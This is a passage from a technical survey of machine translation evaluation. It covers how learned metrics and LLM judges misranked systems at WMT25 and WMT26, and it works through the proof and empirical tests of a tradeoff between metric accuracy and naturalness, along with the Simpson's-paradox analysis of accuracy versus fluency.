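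Language coverage also affected the rankings. For Bhojpuri, an Indian language with little training data, nobody knew whether the learned metrics were reliable, so the organisers used only chrF++. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 40.6, while Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 28.8 and came 21st of 35. Shy-hunyuan-MT lost its lead without the learned metrics, as would be expected if they had overrated it in other languages. But the model is small and may just be weak in Bhojpuri, even though its makers listed the language as supported.

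The 2025 test was also unusually difficult. For news, speech and social media, the organisers estimated each document's difficulty with a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone, and kept the hardest ones. They also scored whole paragraphs of about 100 words, although researchers have mostly checked metrics on single sentences. For speech, systems received an automatic transcript containing errors and could also use the original recording. A system that used the recording to correct a transcript error could lose points, because its translation no longer matched the transcript.

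The human reference translations were another weak point. They were in the winning cluster for seven of 11 language pairs in 2024, but only six of 15 in 2025. In the other pairs, reference-based metrics compared the best systems' output with a translation that annotators considered worse.

The organisers also used the automatic ranking to choose which systems people would judge, because 36 teams took part and there were too many systems for people to evaluate them all. For most language pairs they took the eight constrained systems with the best automatic scores, then added the highest-scoring of the remaining systems until they had 18. All other systems kept their automatic rank as the official result. Annotators might therefore never see the output of a system that produced fluent translations but scored badly on the metrics.

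### Metrics among the best translations

The metrics could also have ranked these systems badly because good translations are hard to tell apart. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues tested this with WMT25's human scores in *In the Blind* (September 2026). For WMT26, they were preparing pseudo-references, which are machine translations that stand in for missing human references. They planned to generate many translations of each document and pick one with QE metrics, so they first needed to know which metric to trust.

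They scored 25,824 translations from 37 systems in seven language pairs, without using references, and compared the results with the annotators' ESA scores:

| Metric | Correlation with ESA among the best translations | Kendall's τ for ranking systems | Pairs of translations in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 0.495 | 0.29 | 58.3% |
| CometKiwi | 0.071 | 0.17 | 56.6% |
| XCOMET | 0.166 | 0.12 | 55.9% |

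The first column covers the 1,409 translations that annotators liked best, one for each paragraph. CometKiwi and XCOMET were almost useless for telling these apart. Some loss of correlation is unavoidable, because these translations averaged 94.2 out of 100 and their scores had little room to differ. But anyone picking the best of many candidates has to choose among translations like these.

MetricX's lead in the first column may be inflated, since this correlation appears to pool all seven language pairs. The best Icelandic translations averaged 83.4 on ESA, and the best Czech–German ones 98.7. MetricX also scored the Icelandic ones much worse, at 7.57 against 3.98 (lower is better). It could therefore correlate well by separating languages, even if it couldn't rank two Icelandic translations correctly. The second column avoids this problem by ranking systems within each language pair. MetricX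 still leads there, but a τ of 0.29 means it ordered only about 65% of system pairs correctly, assuming no ties. XCOMET ordered 56% correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

The 56% to 58% in the last column looks just as poor, but individual human raters may do no better. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. On average, an annotator agreed with experts about which translation was better in only 54.7% of pairs, even though the experts had started from the annotators' scores. The ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of almost 16 points out of 100. System rankings are steadier because they average over many texts, but a single ESA score is a noisy standard for judging any metric.

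Noise in the human scores can't fully explain the learned metrics' poor results, because language-model judges did better on the same kind of data. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) used about 200 English texts from WMT25 for each of two target languages, Chinese and Russian, with eight randomly chosen translations per text. The best learned metric reached a τ of only 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian, while language models that compared two translations at a time reached 0.23 and 0.31.

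The judges did less well at picking the single best translation. For Chinese, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had the highest τ, picked the annotators' favourite in 17.7% of cases, compared with 18.2% for MetricX and 12.5% for guessing. A judge's choice can also change when the two translations are shown in the opposite order. This happened in about 13% of comparisons with Gemini 3.5 Flash and about half with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wu and colleagues therefore made every comparison in both orders, and used the judge to choose the output of their own WMT26 entry. If other teams also use judges to choose their outputs, an automatic ranking that relies on such judges will eventually have the problem that COMET had in 2024.

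### Fluent Russian instead of Kazakh

When Kanojia and colleagues built their pseudo-references, they found that some translations were in the wrong language, an error that all three metrics missed. Seven models, most of them with several prompts, produced up to 26 translations of each document. A first method chose the translation with the best average rank on MetricX and CometKiwi. A language-identification program then flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen translations, although nine of these were correct Indonesian misidentified as Malay. Of the 198 translations that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian.

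In He and colleagues' experiments, such output spread through repeated training. Here no training was needed, because some of the models already wrote Russian when asked for Kazakh, and the metrics rated the Russian better. For one document, a fragment of old film dialogue about a phone call, MetricX gave a fluent Russian version 1.65 and the best Kazakh version 2.58, where lower is better. The other two metrics also ranked the Russian version first, so no weighting of the three would have put a Kazakh version ahead.

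Kanojia and colleagues solved this by subtracting a penalty of 3*p* from a candidate's standardised score, where *p* is the program's confidence that the language is wrong. The Russian version's score dropped from 0.82 to −2.18, so the Kazakh version won with 0.71. With this rule and MetricX as the main metric, the flagged errors disappeared.

Even after the fix, MetricX was still unreliable for choosing among the remaining translations. WMT26's annotators later scored the chosen translations alongside those of the competing systems. The ones by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within two ESA points of the strongest systems, but the ones by a smaller model specialised for translation scored 14 to 17 points behind. Harder documents do not explain the gap, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also competed, scored about the same on both groups of documents (82.8 and 82.5).

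MetricX often gave higher scores to translations that people rated much lower. Kanojia and colleagues note that the developers of the candidate systems may have tuned them on the same families of metrics, which would produce this result. Even without such tuning, the specialised models could have weaknesses that MetricX does not detect.

### 2026: no automatic ranking in advance

For its 2026 conference in Budapest, WMT (2026) announced changes that would remove most of the metrics' influence on the official result. The organisers would not publish a preliminary automatic ranking. They planned to have people evaluate every system except obviously broken ones, and to keep this affordable by choosing the texts for annotation dynamically. They also planned a contrastive evaluation, in which annotators compare systems directly. Many language pairs would have no human reference, and for the rest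 the organisers encouraged translators to correct a machine translation instead of translating from scratch.

The WMT26 results below give only part of the ranking, because they come from papers that used its scores rather than from the organisers' findings paper. Kanojia and colleagues found a Kendall's τ of 0.63 between the human ranking and 38 systems' chrF scores, measured against the pseudo-references. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation written from scratch, 30 systems could be compared using either reference. The τ was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human ones.

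GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score against the pseudo-references, but the annotators ranked it eighth. It had written 23% of those references, so its score was partly for matching its own wording. An overlap metric can therefore be biased towards a system even if nobody optimised the system for that metric.

WMT26 had a separate task on automatic evaluation. *Hy-MT3* reprints some of its results, averaged over eight language pairs. Soft pairwise accuracy measures how well metrics agree with people on systems. For single texts, the measure of agreement is the correlation between metric and human score differences for pairs of translations.

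| Automatic score | Agreement on systems | Agreement on single texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU (a version of BLEU) | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

Both overlap metrics matched human rankings of the systems more closely than the COMET metrics that had largely replaced them. Over-optimisation could be the reason, since developers now train and select systems with COMET and related metrics but seldom with chrF.

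The design of WMT26 offers other explanations. Annotators counted failures to follow special instructions, such as those about tone or file format, as errors, but ordinary COMET models do not take those instructions as input. Where a reference was a corrected machine translation, chrF may also have given strong systems higher scores because their wording was similar to the reference. The lack of a reference alone probably does not explain why CometKiwi came last, because Gemini 3.6 Flash had no reference either and came first.

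## 2025: the proof of a tradeoff

Flamich and colleagues argue that optimising a metric, however good, cannot produce a system that is both accurate and perfectly natural. Errors in the metric could explain almost every failure described so far, from BLEU's scrambled sentences to BLEURT's hotel review, but on their account, fixing those errors would not end over-optimisation. They adapted their proof from a result about repairing damaged images. The mathematics is mostly simple, but further assumptions are needed to conclude from it that meaning and fluency conflict.

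### Blurred images and missing zeros

Blau and Michaeli (2018), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, studied software that removes noise from an image or enlarges a small one. Developers judge it by its distortion, the average difference between the restored image and the original, and by how real the result looks. The software with the least distortion often produced less convincing images. Researchers usually blamed the distortion measures and looked for better ones, much as translation researchers did with BLEU.

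A small example shows why better measures might not help. Suppose the original is one of the numbers −1, 0 and 1, and the software receives it with random noise added. To minimise the average squared error, the software should output the average of the possible originals, weighted by their probabilities. The result is a number such as 0.3, which cannot be the original. The same averaging blurs images.

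A measure that counts only exact matches avoids this, because the software scores best by picking the most probable original. But suppose that −1 and 1 each make up 40% of the originals, 0 makes up the other 20%, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The most probable original is then never 0, even when the software receives exactly 0. Every output is a possible original, but the software never outputs 0, although a fifth of the originals are 0. Blau and Michaeli found the same effect with noisy pictures, of which one in eleven was originally blank and the rest were handwritten digits. As they added noise, picking the most probable original produced more and more blanks, because the blank was far more common than any particular picture of a digit.

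They defined how real the images look by a guessing game. An observer sees one image, which is equally likely to be real or restored, and guesses which it is. The best possible observer is right with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12 D_{\text{TV}}$, where the total variation distance compares how often each image *y* occurs in the two collections:

$$D_{\text{TV}}(Q,R)=\tfrac12\sum_y|Q(y)-R(y)|$$

The distance is 0 if both contain the same images in the same proportions, in which case the observer can do no better than chance. It is 1 if they have no images in common.

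Blau and Michaeli proved that, for any measure of distortion, reducing the permitted distortion can never improve the best attainable realism. They also compared 16 algorithms for enlarging images to four times their size, and none combined very low distortion with a very natural look. Among the algorithms that came closest, those with less distortion looked less natural, though among weaker algorithms both qualities could improve together. The general claim depends on the proof, because a sample of 16 does not show that the missing combination is impossible.

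### Accuracy and naturalness as formulas

Restoring an image means recovering one original, but a translation has no single original to recover, and it is in a different language from its source. Flamich and colleagues therefore had to generalise the definitions. They describe a translation system by the probability $Q(y\mid x)$ that it translates the source *x* as *y*. A metric Δ measures how bad a candidate $y^c$ is, given the source and a reference $y^r$. Accuracy is the average of this penalty with the sign reversed:

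$$\text{Acc}(Q)=-E\big[\Delta(x,y^r,y^c)\big]$$

The average is over pairs of sources and human translations, and over the candidates the system might produce. The definition covers BLEU, which doesn't use the source, and QE metrics, which don't use the reference. "Accuracy" here means whatever the metric measures, which may differ from how fully a translation conveys the source's meaning.

Naturalness requires the system's output distribution, which is how often it produces each text over all the sources it translates:

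$$Q_y(y)=\sum_x P(x)\,Q(y\mid x)$$

The developer compares this with a reference distribution *R*, which describes text originally written in the target language. Naturalness is the distance between the two, again with the sign reversed:

$$\text{Nat}(Q)=-D(Q_y,R)$$

The distance *D* can be total variation or any other measure that is zero only for identical distributions. Naturalness is therefore 0 when perfect and negative otherwise. The developer can choose *R* to suit the purpose, for example by using only legal texts or by leaving out swear words. Human translations would be a poor choice for *R* because they contain translationese.

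One way to understand these distances is to imagine critics who each give every text a score. A critic might count contractions, for example, and compare the average in the system's dialogue with the average in original English dialogue. Total variation depends on the critic who can best tell the two apart. Flamich and colleagues propose averaging over critics *f* instead:

$$D_1(Q_y,R)=E_f\Big|E_{y\sim Q_y}[f(y)]-E_{y\sim R}[f(y)]\Big|$$

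If every critic gives original text a penalty of zero, this distance is the average penalty the critics give the system's output. Human fluency ratings can then serve as a rough estimate of naturalness.

A system can easily be natural if accuracy doesn't matter. It could ignore the source and print a random sentence from an English newspaper, which no observer could distinguish from real English. The interesting quantity is the best accuracy that any system can reach while keeping its naturalness at *N* or higher:

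$$A(N)=\max_Q\ \text{Acc}(Q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{Nat}(Q)\ge N$$

This function describes the frontier.

### The shape of the frontier

Theorem 3.1 has two parts. The first is that *A(N)* never increases as *N* increases. Every system with a naturalness of at least −0.1 also has a naturalness of at least −0.3, so the systems that meet the stricter requirement are a subset of those that meet the looser one. The best system in the subset cannot be more accurate than the best in the full group. Therefore $A(-0.1)\le A(-0.3)$, and the same argument holds for any two levels.

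The second part is that *A(N)* is concave, so the curve between any two of its points never falls below the straight line joining them. This part requires the distance *D* to be convex, meaning that a mixture of two distributions is no further from *R* than the average of their two distances. Total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence are both convex.

The proof mixes two systems, as Blau and Michaeli had done with two image restorers. Let $Q_0$ be the most accurate system with a naturalness of at least $N_0$, and $Q_1$ the most accurate with at least $N_1$. Build a third system that tosses a weighted coin for each source, then uses $Q_0$ with probability λ and $Q_1$ otherwise. Its accuracy is the weighted average of the two accuracies, and convexity guarantees that its naturalness is at least the weighted average of the two levels:

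$$\text{Acc}(Q_\lambda)=\lambda A(N_0)+(1-\lambda)A(N_1),\qquad \text{Nat}(Q_\lambda)\ge\lambda N_0+(1-\lambda)N_1$$

The best system at that averaged level of naturalness must be at least as accurate as this mixture, so

$$A\big(\lambda N_0+(1-\lambda)N_1\big)\ \ge\ \lambda A(N_0)+(1-\lambda)A(N_1)$$

and the curve is concave.

Because the frontier is concave, a developer who moves along it from the most natural point towards the most accurate one loses at least as much naturalness with each equal gain in accuracy as with the one before. The rate of loss is therefore highest near the accuracy maximum, where a small gain in accuracy may require a large loss of naturalness. However, the theorem is also consistent with a constant rate, and it does not establish how large the losses are.

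More is known about the tradeoff for images. Blau and Michaeli proved that perfect realism never requires more than twice the smallest possible squared error. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) addressed the exact tradeoff curve, which was then still an open question. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the formula for squared error when distance from real images is measured by Wasserstein-2, which depends on how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the most accurate restorer's output is at distance $p^*$ from real images, reducing the distance to $p$ adds $(p^*-p)^2$ to the squared error.

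With $p^*=1$, reducing the distance by a tenth adds 0.01 to the error, while removing it completely adds 1. A developer who insisted on removing the last 0.01 of error would therefore give up a tenth of the attainable realism. The formula does not apply to BLEU or COMET, which do not measure squared error, so the tradeoff could follow a different curve in translation.

### Two good translations

Suppose people translate "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" as "my teacher is nice" 60% of the time and as "my teacher is kind" 40% of the time, and both translations are equally good. The metric gives the system one point if its translation is identical to that of a randomly chosen translator, and zero otherwise. For now, let *R* be what the human translators write.

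If the system writes "nice" with probability *q*, its expected score is $0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$, and its total variation distance from human usage is $|q-0.6|$.

| Share of "nice" | Accuracy | Distance from human usage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.4 |

Copying human proportions gives a score of 0.52, and always writing "nice" gives 0.60. The frontier runs between these two systems. Along it, the distance is $d=q-0.6$, so accuracy is $0.52+0.2d$. Since $N=-d$,

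$$A(N)=0.52-0.2N\qquad\text{for } -0.4\le N\le 0$$

If the developer tolerates a distance above 0.4, the best accuracy stays at 0.60. The first three rows of the table show where the frontier ends, because a system that writes "nice" less often than people do could improve on both measures by writing it more often.

This frontier is a straight line, where each 0.1 of distance adds 0.02 of accuracy. It bends once there is a second source sentence. Suppose the second sentence is as frequent as the first, and people use its two translations 90% and 10% of the time. Matching people's frequencies on both sentences gives an average accuracy of 0.67 at distance 0. Accuracy rises with the least added distance if the system always writes the more common translation of the second sentence, which gives an accuracy of 0.71 at distance 0.05. Doing the same for the first sentence raises accuracy by another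 0.04, to 0.75, but increases the distance to 0.25, so the same gain in accuracy loses four times as much naturalness.

Every sentence the system writes in the example is fluent. A reader would find nothing wrong with a single translation, but after reading a thousand might notice that none of them describes a teacher as kind. The same unnaturalness appeared in the machine translations into German that used the most frequent synonym more often than original German did.

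### Human translation as the standard

In the example, *R* was the distribution of human translations. Flamich and colleagues exclude this case from their main argument and deal with it separately in Theorem B.1, which generalises one of Blau and Michaeli's theorems.

A metric is distribution preserving for a set of translations if the system that maximises it produces the same overall mix of sentences as the human translators did. It is stably distribution preserving if this remains true after any sufficiently small change to the data. Theorem B.1 shows that no metric is stably distribution preserving when the source does not always determine the translation ($H[y\mid x]>0$). Practically all real text meets this condition.

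The word "stably" matters because a system that maximises an accuracy metric can match human word frequencies by luck. Suppose "nett" and "freundlich" are equally common in the source, and people translate "nett" as "nice" 60% of the time and "kind" 40%, but "freundlich" as "nice" 40% of the time and "kind" 60%. People then write each English word half the time. The system with the best exact-match score always translates "nett" as "nice" and "freundlich" as "kind", so it also writes each word half the time. But if "nett" makes up 60% of the source, people write "nice" 52% of the time and the system writes it 60% of the time.

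The proof starts from the assumption that a stably distribution-preserving metric exists. The best system picks the best output for each source separately, so it stays the same when the source frequencies change. For its output to match human output after every small change in those frequencies, it must translate each source in the human proportions, for example writing "nice" for "nett" 60% of the time and "kind" 40%. But this mixture can only be optimal if the metric gives both words the same expected score. Always writing "nice" would then score just as well, so maximising the metric does not guarantee human proportions, which contradicts the assumption.

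The contradiction arises because the definition requires the highest-scoring system to be natural, while a tie allows an unnatural system to score just as high. Blau and Michaeli treat ties in a separate theorem and prove only that at least one of the top-scoring systems is unnatural. Theorem B.1 therefore shows that optimising a metric cannot guarantee naturalness by itself, but the top-scoring systems may still include a natural one, which a developer might find by some other criterion.

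### Whether there has to be a conflict

Theorem 3.1 alone does not establish a conflict either, because a frontier that "never increases" can be flat, and a flat line is also concave. If any of the most accurate systems is perfectly natural, the frontier is flat and there is no tradeoff. If none is, the frontier falls somewhere, and because it is concave, it then keeps falling until naturalness is perfect. Whether there is a tradeoff therefore depends on whether a most accurate system can have exactly the output distribution *R*.

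A developer could make the most accurate system perfectly natural by definition, by declaring its output to be *R*, the standard of natural English. Flamich and colleagues reject this because *R* would then depend on the parallel data, the source texts paired with their human translations. English would have one standard of naturalness for translations from German and another for translations from Japanese. They require *R* to be independent of the parallel data, and argue that the most accurate system is then "exceedingly unlikely" to match it by coincidence.

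That seems right for an exact match, but it is a judgement about likelihood, which the proof does not establish. An inexact match may also be enough in practice, because the frontier might fall too little for anyone to notice. The theorem does not quantify the fall, but Flamich and colleagues expect it to be small between close languages such as Spanish and Catalan, and larger between distant ones such as German and Japanese.

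A coincidence is also more likely when the metric allows many ties. In the example with "nice" and "kind", a metric that accepted both translations would give every system the full score. The frontier would be flat, and copying human proportions would not lower the score. The conflict in that example came from a fault in the metric, since exact matching penalises a good translation. A faultless measure of meaning would conflict with fluency only where the natural wording itself loses or adds meaning, as it does when English speakers leave out the teacher's sex.

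News translated from German will mention Bielefeld and the Bundestag more often than news written in English does, however well the system translates it. Because *R* must be independent of the source, an observer could use this difference to identify the translations, so they would not be perfectly natural under the definition. The system could close this gap only by changing what the news is about. Some of the conflict that the theory predicts is therefore between translating faithfully and writing about the usual English topics, and no reader would fault a translation for keeping the topics of its source. A developer could avoid this conflict by building *R* from English texts on the same subjects, but *R* would then depend on the source again.

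The proof also works for any metric, including a bad one. Flamich and colleagues require a metric to give its best score to a translation identical to the reference or equivalent in meaning, which they admit is hard to prove for neural metrics. But neither part of Theorem 3.1 uses this requirement. If accuracy means the BLEURT score, the system that always printed a German hotel review is near the accurate end of the frontier, though its output is certainly unnatural. The theory therefore predicts a loss of naturalness near the top of a metric's scale whether the metric is faulty or meaning and naturalness really conflict. Separating the two explanations requires evidence that the translations with the highest scores also carry more of the meaning.

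### Improving on both

The theorem describes the best attainable pairs of accuracy and naturalness, but not how an optimiser approaches them. A system below that frontier may be able to improve on both. Flamich and colleagues use this to explain why optimising for BLEU initially makes output more natural.

The two-translation example can reproduce this pattern. Suppose a poor system writes "nice" 30% of the time, "kind" 20%, and something garbled the other 50%. Its accuracy is 0.26 and its distance from human usage is 0.50. Training then steadily moves probability from the other two outputs to "nice", which has the highest expected score. When the system writes "nice" 60% of the time, accuracy has risen to 0.41 and the distance has fallen to 0.29, mainly because there is less garbled text. After that, accuracy keeps rising to 0.60, but the distance grows again to 0.40 because "nice" is now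 too common and "kind" is disappearing.

The early gain in naturalness depends on the starting point and on the route the optimiser takes. A system that already copied human proportions would lose naturalness from the first step. From another starting point, an optimiser could remove the garbled text first and reach human proportions before any conflict arose. Even when accuracy and naturalness can both improve, a given optimiser may not improve both.

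The theory also does not explain why a system would lose both meaning and fluency, as happened when Smith and colleagues raised BLEU directly. The sentences they started from were better in both respects, so the search moved away from the frontier between meaning and fluency as it raised the score. A developer cannot calculate where that frontier lies without searching all possible translation systems.

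### Single sentences and whole outputs

The theory has no measure of naturalness for single sentences, and the theorem does not imply that any particular translation must lose accuracy to gain fluency, or the reverse. Flamich and colleagues point out that many translations are both perfectly accurate and fluent. For example, the German for "The train leaves at six" can keep the full meaning and sound ordinary.

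Conversely, naturalness can fall without fluency falling, as with the teachers who are always nice. Readers would notice the fall in individual translations only if the most accurate wording were often awkward in itself. How often that happens depends on the languages and texts, and can't be determined from the proof.

*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) extends this result from translation systems to the metrics used to rank them. If one system is more accurate and another more fluent, a single score can match only one of the two rankings. Researchers usually choose a metric by checking how well it agrees with human ratings of a particular set of systems. If those systems differ more in accuracy than in fluency, the check will favour a metric that gives more weight to accuracy, and developers who then optimise for that metric will push their systems towards accuracy too.

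## 2024–2025: accuracy and fluency measured separately

Researchers have to score accuracy and fluency separately to find out how often the most accurate wording of a sentence is awkward, and WMT's MQM annotations let them do this. Studies from 2024 and 2025 found that, among good translations, the more accurate ones are often less fluent. But the effect in human ratings is small, and some of it may come from how the researchers measured it.

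### Simpson's paradox

In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) argue that accuracy and fluency rise and fall together across a large collection of sentences, but that among translations of the same sentence, more of one tends to mean less of the other. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The authors use it to reconcile the similar scores raters have long given for accuracy and fluency, which were almost perfectly correlated in the ALPAC study, with the intuition that keeping every detail of the source must sometimes make a translation less fluent.

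One of their examples is the sentence "I issued you a refund of the book", which WMT systems translated into German in eight different ways. The table shows three of them. Each score is 25 minus the penalty points for errors of that kind.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 |
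| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 |

The verb "gab" means "gave", which is less exact than "issued". The last translation uses the exact verb, but in a past tense that Germans use mainly in formal writing. Across the eight translations, the correlation between accuracy and fluency is −0.76.

Suppose a harder sentence also has three translations, each scoring ten points lower on both scales than the corresponding translation of the easy sentence. The correlation is −0.85 within each sentence but +0.95 over all six translations, because scores differ much more between the two sentences than among the translations of either one. A translation system chooses only among translations of the sentence it is given, so the negative correlation is the one that matters for over-optimisation.

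Lim and colleagues tested this on two collections with human error annotations. One contained 11,219 segments, mostly single sentences, from WMT's 2020 to 2023 tests, with an average of about ten machine translations each. The other contained 1,079 segments from the Russian Learner Translator Corpus. In both, most correlations within a segment were negative, and they were significantly lower than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

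Across all the machine translations combined, the correlation was +0.39, so these data show the full reversal. For the learners it was −0.09, close to zero. The researchers suspect a ceiling effect, since 71% of the learners' sentences had full marks for accuracy and 64% for fluency.

The tradeoff in the machine translations is weak, however. A t-test comparing the real correlations with the shuffled ones gave a t-statistic of −3.3. With 11,219 segments, the average difference is only about 3% of its standard deviation. The learners' t-statistic of −7.2 corresponds to about 22%. These percentages would be somewhat higher if the researchers left out segments whose translations all had the same score, because no correlation can be computed for them.

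Annotators assign each error to a single type, which could also produce some of the tradeoff. If most translations of a sentence contain just one error, those with a meaning error will get a perfect fluency score and those with a style error will get a perfect accuracy score. The scores will then be negatively correlated even if improving one quality doesn't require sacrificing the other.

Even the refund example may not require a choice between accuracy and fluency. Another of the eight translations, "Ich habe Ihnen das Buch zurückerstattet", received full marks for fluency and an average of 24.2 for accuracy. Several systems produced it, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Since an accuracy error takes off at least one point, this translation must have received full marks for both in at least one annotation.

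### The same tradeoff in probabilities

Lim and colleagues also measured the two qualities with a translation model, using probabilities in place of human ratings. They took the probability of the translation on its own, $p(y)$, as a measure of fluency. For accuracy, they used $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of recovering the source *x* when translating *y* back. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$\log p(x\mid y)+\log p(y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)$$

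For a given source sentence, $p(x)$ is fixed. If a translator considers only good translations, and the model assigns them all about the same probability, $p(y\mid x)$ hardly varies either. The right-hand side is then nearly constant, so when one term on the left increases, the other has to decrease.

The researchers estimated these probabilities with a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB. They added a third collection, made up of 399 human-translated segments in 13 language pairs. The correlation across each whole collection was between 0.63 and 0.69, but most correlations within a segment were negative. For WMT's machine translations, the t-statistic was −62, a far stronger effect than in the human ratings.

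Sentence length probably explains much of the contrast. A long sentence has a low probability in either direction, which makes the overall correlation positive. But among translations of the same sentence, a longer one is itself less probable and often makes the source easier to recover. For example, "Ich habe Ihnen das Buch zurückerstattet" has a log probability of −43.5, and the log probability of the source given this translation is −17.3. For the longer "Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus", the figures are −70.0 and −6.4.

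In a simulation that replaced sentences with random numbers, the tradeoff was stronger among the best tenth of candidates than among all of them, as expected near the frontier. The simulation also predicted stronger tradeoffs for unusual source sentences, which held weakly for the model's probabilities but not for human ratings. How strong a sentence's tradeoff was in the probabilities was also unrelated to how strong it was in the ratings (the correlation was 0.02 for the WMT data), so the probabilities can't identify the sentences where readers would notice a conflict.

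### A thousand candidates for each sentence

Flamich and colleagues tried to approximate the frontier itself. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, write 1,024 translations of each sentence in WMT's 2024 English–German test. They then selected the candidate *y* with the highest value of

$$\text{accuracy}(y)+\gamma\,\frac{\log\Gamma(y)}{|y|}$$

The accuracy score was either chrF or COMET, measured against the human reference. $\Gamma(y)$ is the probability that a small language model, Gemma 2, assigns to the German text, and $|y|$ is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The weight γ sets how much naturalness counts.

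These made-up scores for "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" show how the selection works:

| Candidate | Accuracy | Log probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| my female teacher is nice | 0.95 | −4.0 |
| my teacher is nice | 0.90 | −3.0 |
| the teacher is nice | 0.80 | −2.5 |

When γ is below 0.05, the selected translation is "my female teacher is nice". Between 0.05 and 0.2, it is "my teacher is nice", and above 0.2 it is "the teacher is nice", which omits whose teacher she is. Flamich and colleagues varied γ from 0.0001 to 10,000 and plotted the average accuracy and log probability of the selected translations. For both chrF and COMET, accuracy fell as log probability rose, and the curve was concave. The researchers concluded that the experiment verified their theory.

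However, selecting by a weighted sum produces this shape from almost any set of candidates. Suppose a weight $\gamma_1$ leads to an average accuracy $a_1$ and log probability $n_1$, and a larger weight $\gamma_2$ leads to $a_2$ and $n_2$. Each selection has the highest total at its own weight, so

$$a_1+\gamma_1n_1\ge a_2+\gamma_1n_2,\qquad a_2+\gamma_2n_2\ge a_1+\gamma_2n_1$$

Rearranging these gives

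$$\gamma_1(n_2-n_1)\ \le\ a_1-a_2\ \le\ \gamma_2(n_2-n_1)$$

Since $\gamma_2$ is larger than $\gamma_1$, $n_2$ is at least $n_1$, so $a_2$ is at most $a_1$. The accuracy lost per unit of log probability gained lies between the two weights, so it grows as the weight grows, which makes the curve concave. In the example, the loss is 0.05 per unit for the first change of candidate and 0.2 for the next.

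There would be no tradeoff only if, for every sentence, the same candidate had the best accuracy score and log probability. With 1,024 candidates this would hardly ever happen, even if the scores differed only by random error. The experiment can therefore measure how much one score falls when candidates are selected for the other, but it could not have contradicted the theorem.

The plotted curve is also too optimistic, as Flamich and colleagues point out. They selected the best candidate for each sentence separately and then averaged, which always gives a result at least as good as choosing one system for all sentences. They also used each sentence's reference translation to make the selection, which a working system does not have. But 1,024 samples from one model may leave out better translations, which would place the curve too low.

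Log probability has a problem of its own as a measure of naturalness, because it rewards bland and repetitive text. Suppose English speakers say "my teacher is nice" 60% of the time and "my teacher is kind" 40%, and a language model has learned these proportions exactly. A system that copies them has an average negative log probability of

$$-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4=0.67$$

A system that always writes "nice" scores $-\ln 0.6=0.51$. Lower is better, so the monotonous system gets the better score even though it is further from natural usage. Flamich and colleagues explain that this happens because the average equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from natural text plus the entropy of the system's output, so a system can also improve its score by varying its output less. They propose correcting for this using the output's compressed size, from a program such as Zip, but did not do so for the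 curve.

They compared the results with 20,000 entries of original German news. Gemma 2 assigned the news a higher probability than the output of any system they examined, so more probable output was closer to the news, at least in this respect. But output can match the average probability of natural text without matching its variety.

### Where the WMT24 systems fall

Flamich and colleagues placed the systems from WMT's 2024 English–German task on the same plot. All were below the curve, and the systems people had ranked highest were closest to it.

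For a more direct test, the team used human ratings. They sorted the errors marked in WMT's MQM ratings for English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese into accuracy and fluency errors, and calculated a separate score for each type. Greater accuracy went with greater fluency among the weaker systems, but tended to go with lower fluency among the strongest, most clearly for English–German and Japanese–Chinese.

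Unbabel's system, Tower-v2, scored high on accuracy but compared less well with its rivals on fluency. Flamich and colleagues attribute this to optimising the system with COMET.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is between different systems, while the claim is about the effect of optimising one system harder. Tower-v2 also differed from its rivals in size and training data. To isolate the effect of COMET, annotators would need to compare Tower-v2's output with and without selection by COMET.

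Some of the negative relationship among the best systems would appear even if accuracy and fluency did not conflict. If the leading systems all have about three penalty points per segment, a system with one fewer point for accuracy must have about one more for fluency. Comparing only systems with similar totals makes the two parts move in opposite directions, just as holding $p(y\mid x)$ constant did for the probabilities.

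The boundary between accuracy and fluency also depends partly on researchers' choices. For German and Chinese, Flamich and colleagues counted a term that does not suit the context as a fluency error, whereas Lim and colleagues counted terminology errors as accuracy errors. For Spanish, WMT used a different list of error types, and Flamich and colleagues counted a wrong term as an accuracy error. A system that often picks the wrong technical term could therefore look less fluent in one analysis and less accurate in another.

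Flamich and colleagues also plotted automatic metrics against human fluency scores. BLEU and chrF rose with fluency only up to the level of fairly weak systems, while neural metrics kept rising until much higher fluency scores. Optimising for a neural metric should therefore reduce fluency less than optimising for BLEU, though their theory predicts that some conflict between accuracy and fluency remains.

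### How far metrics lean towards accuracy

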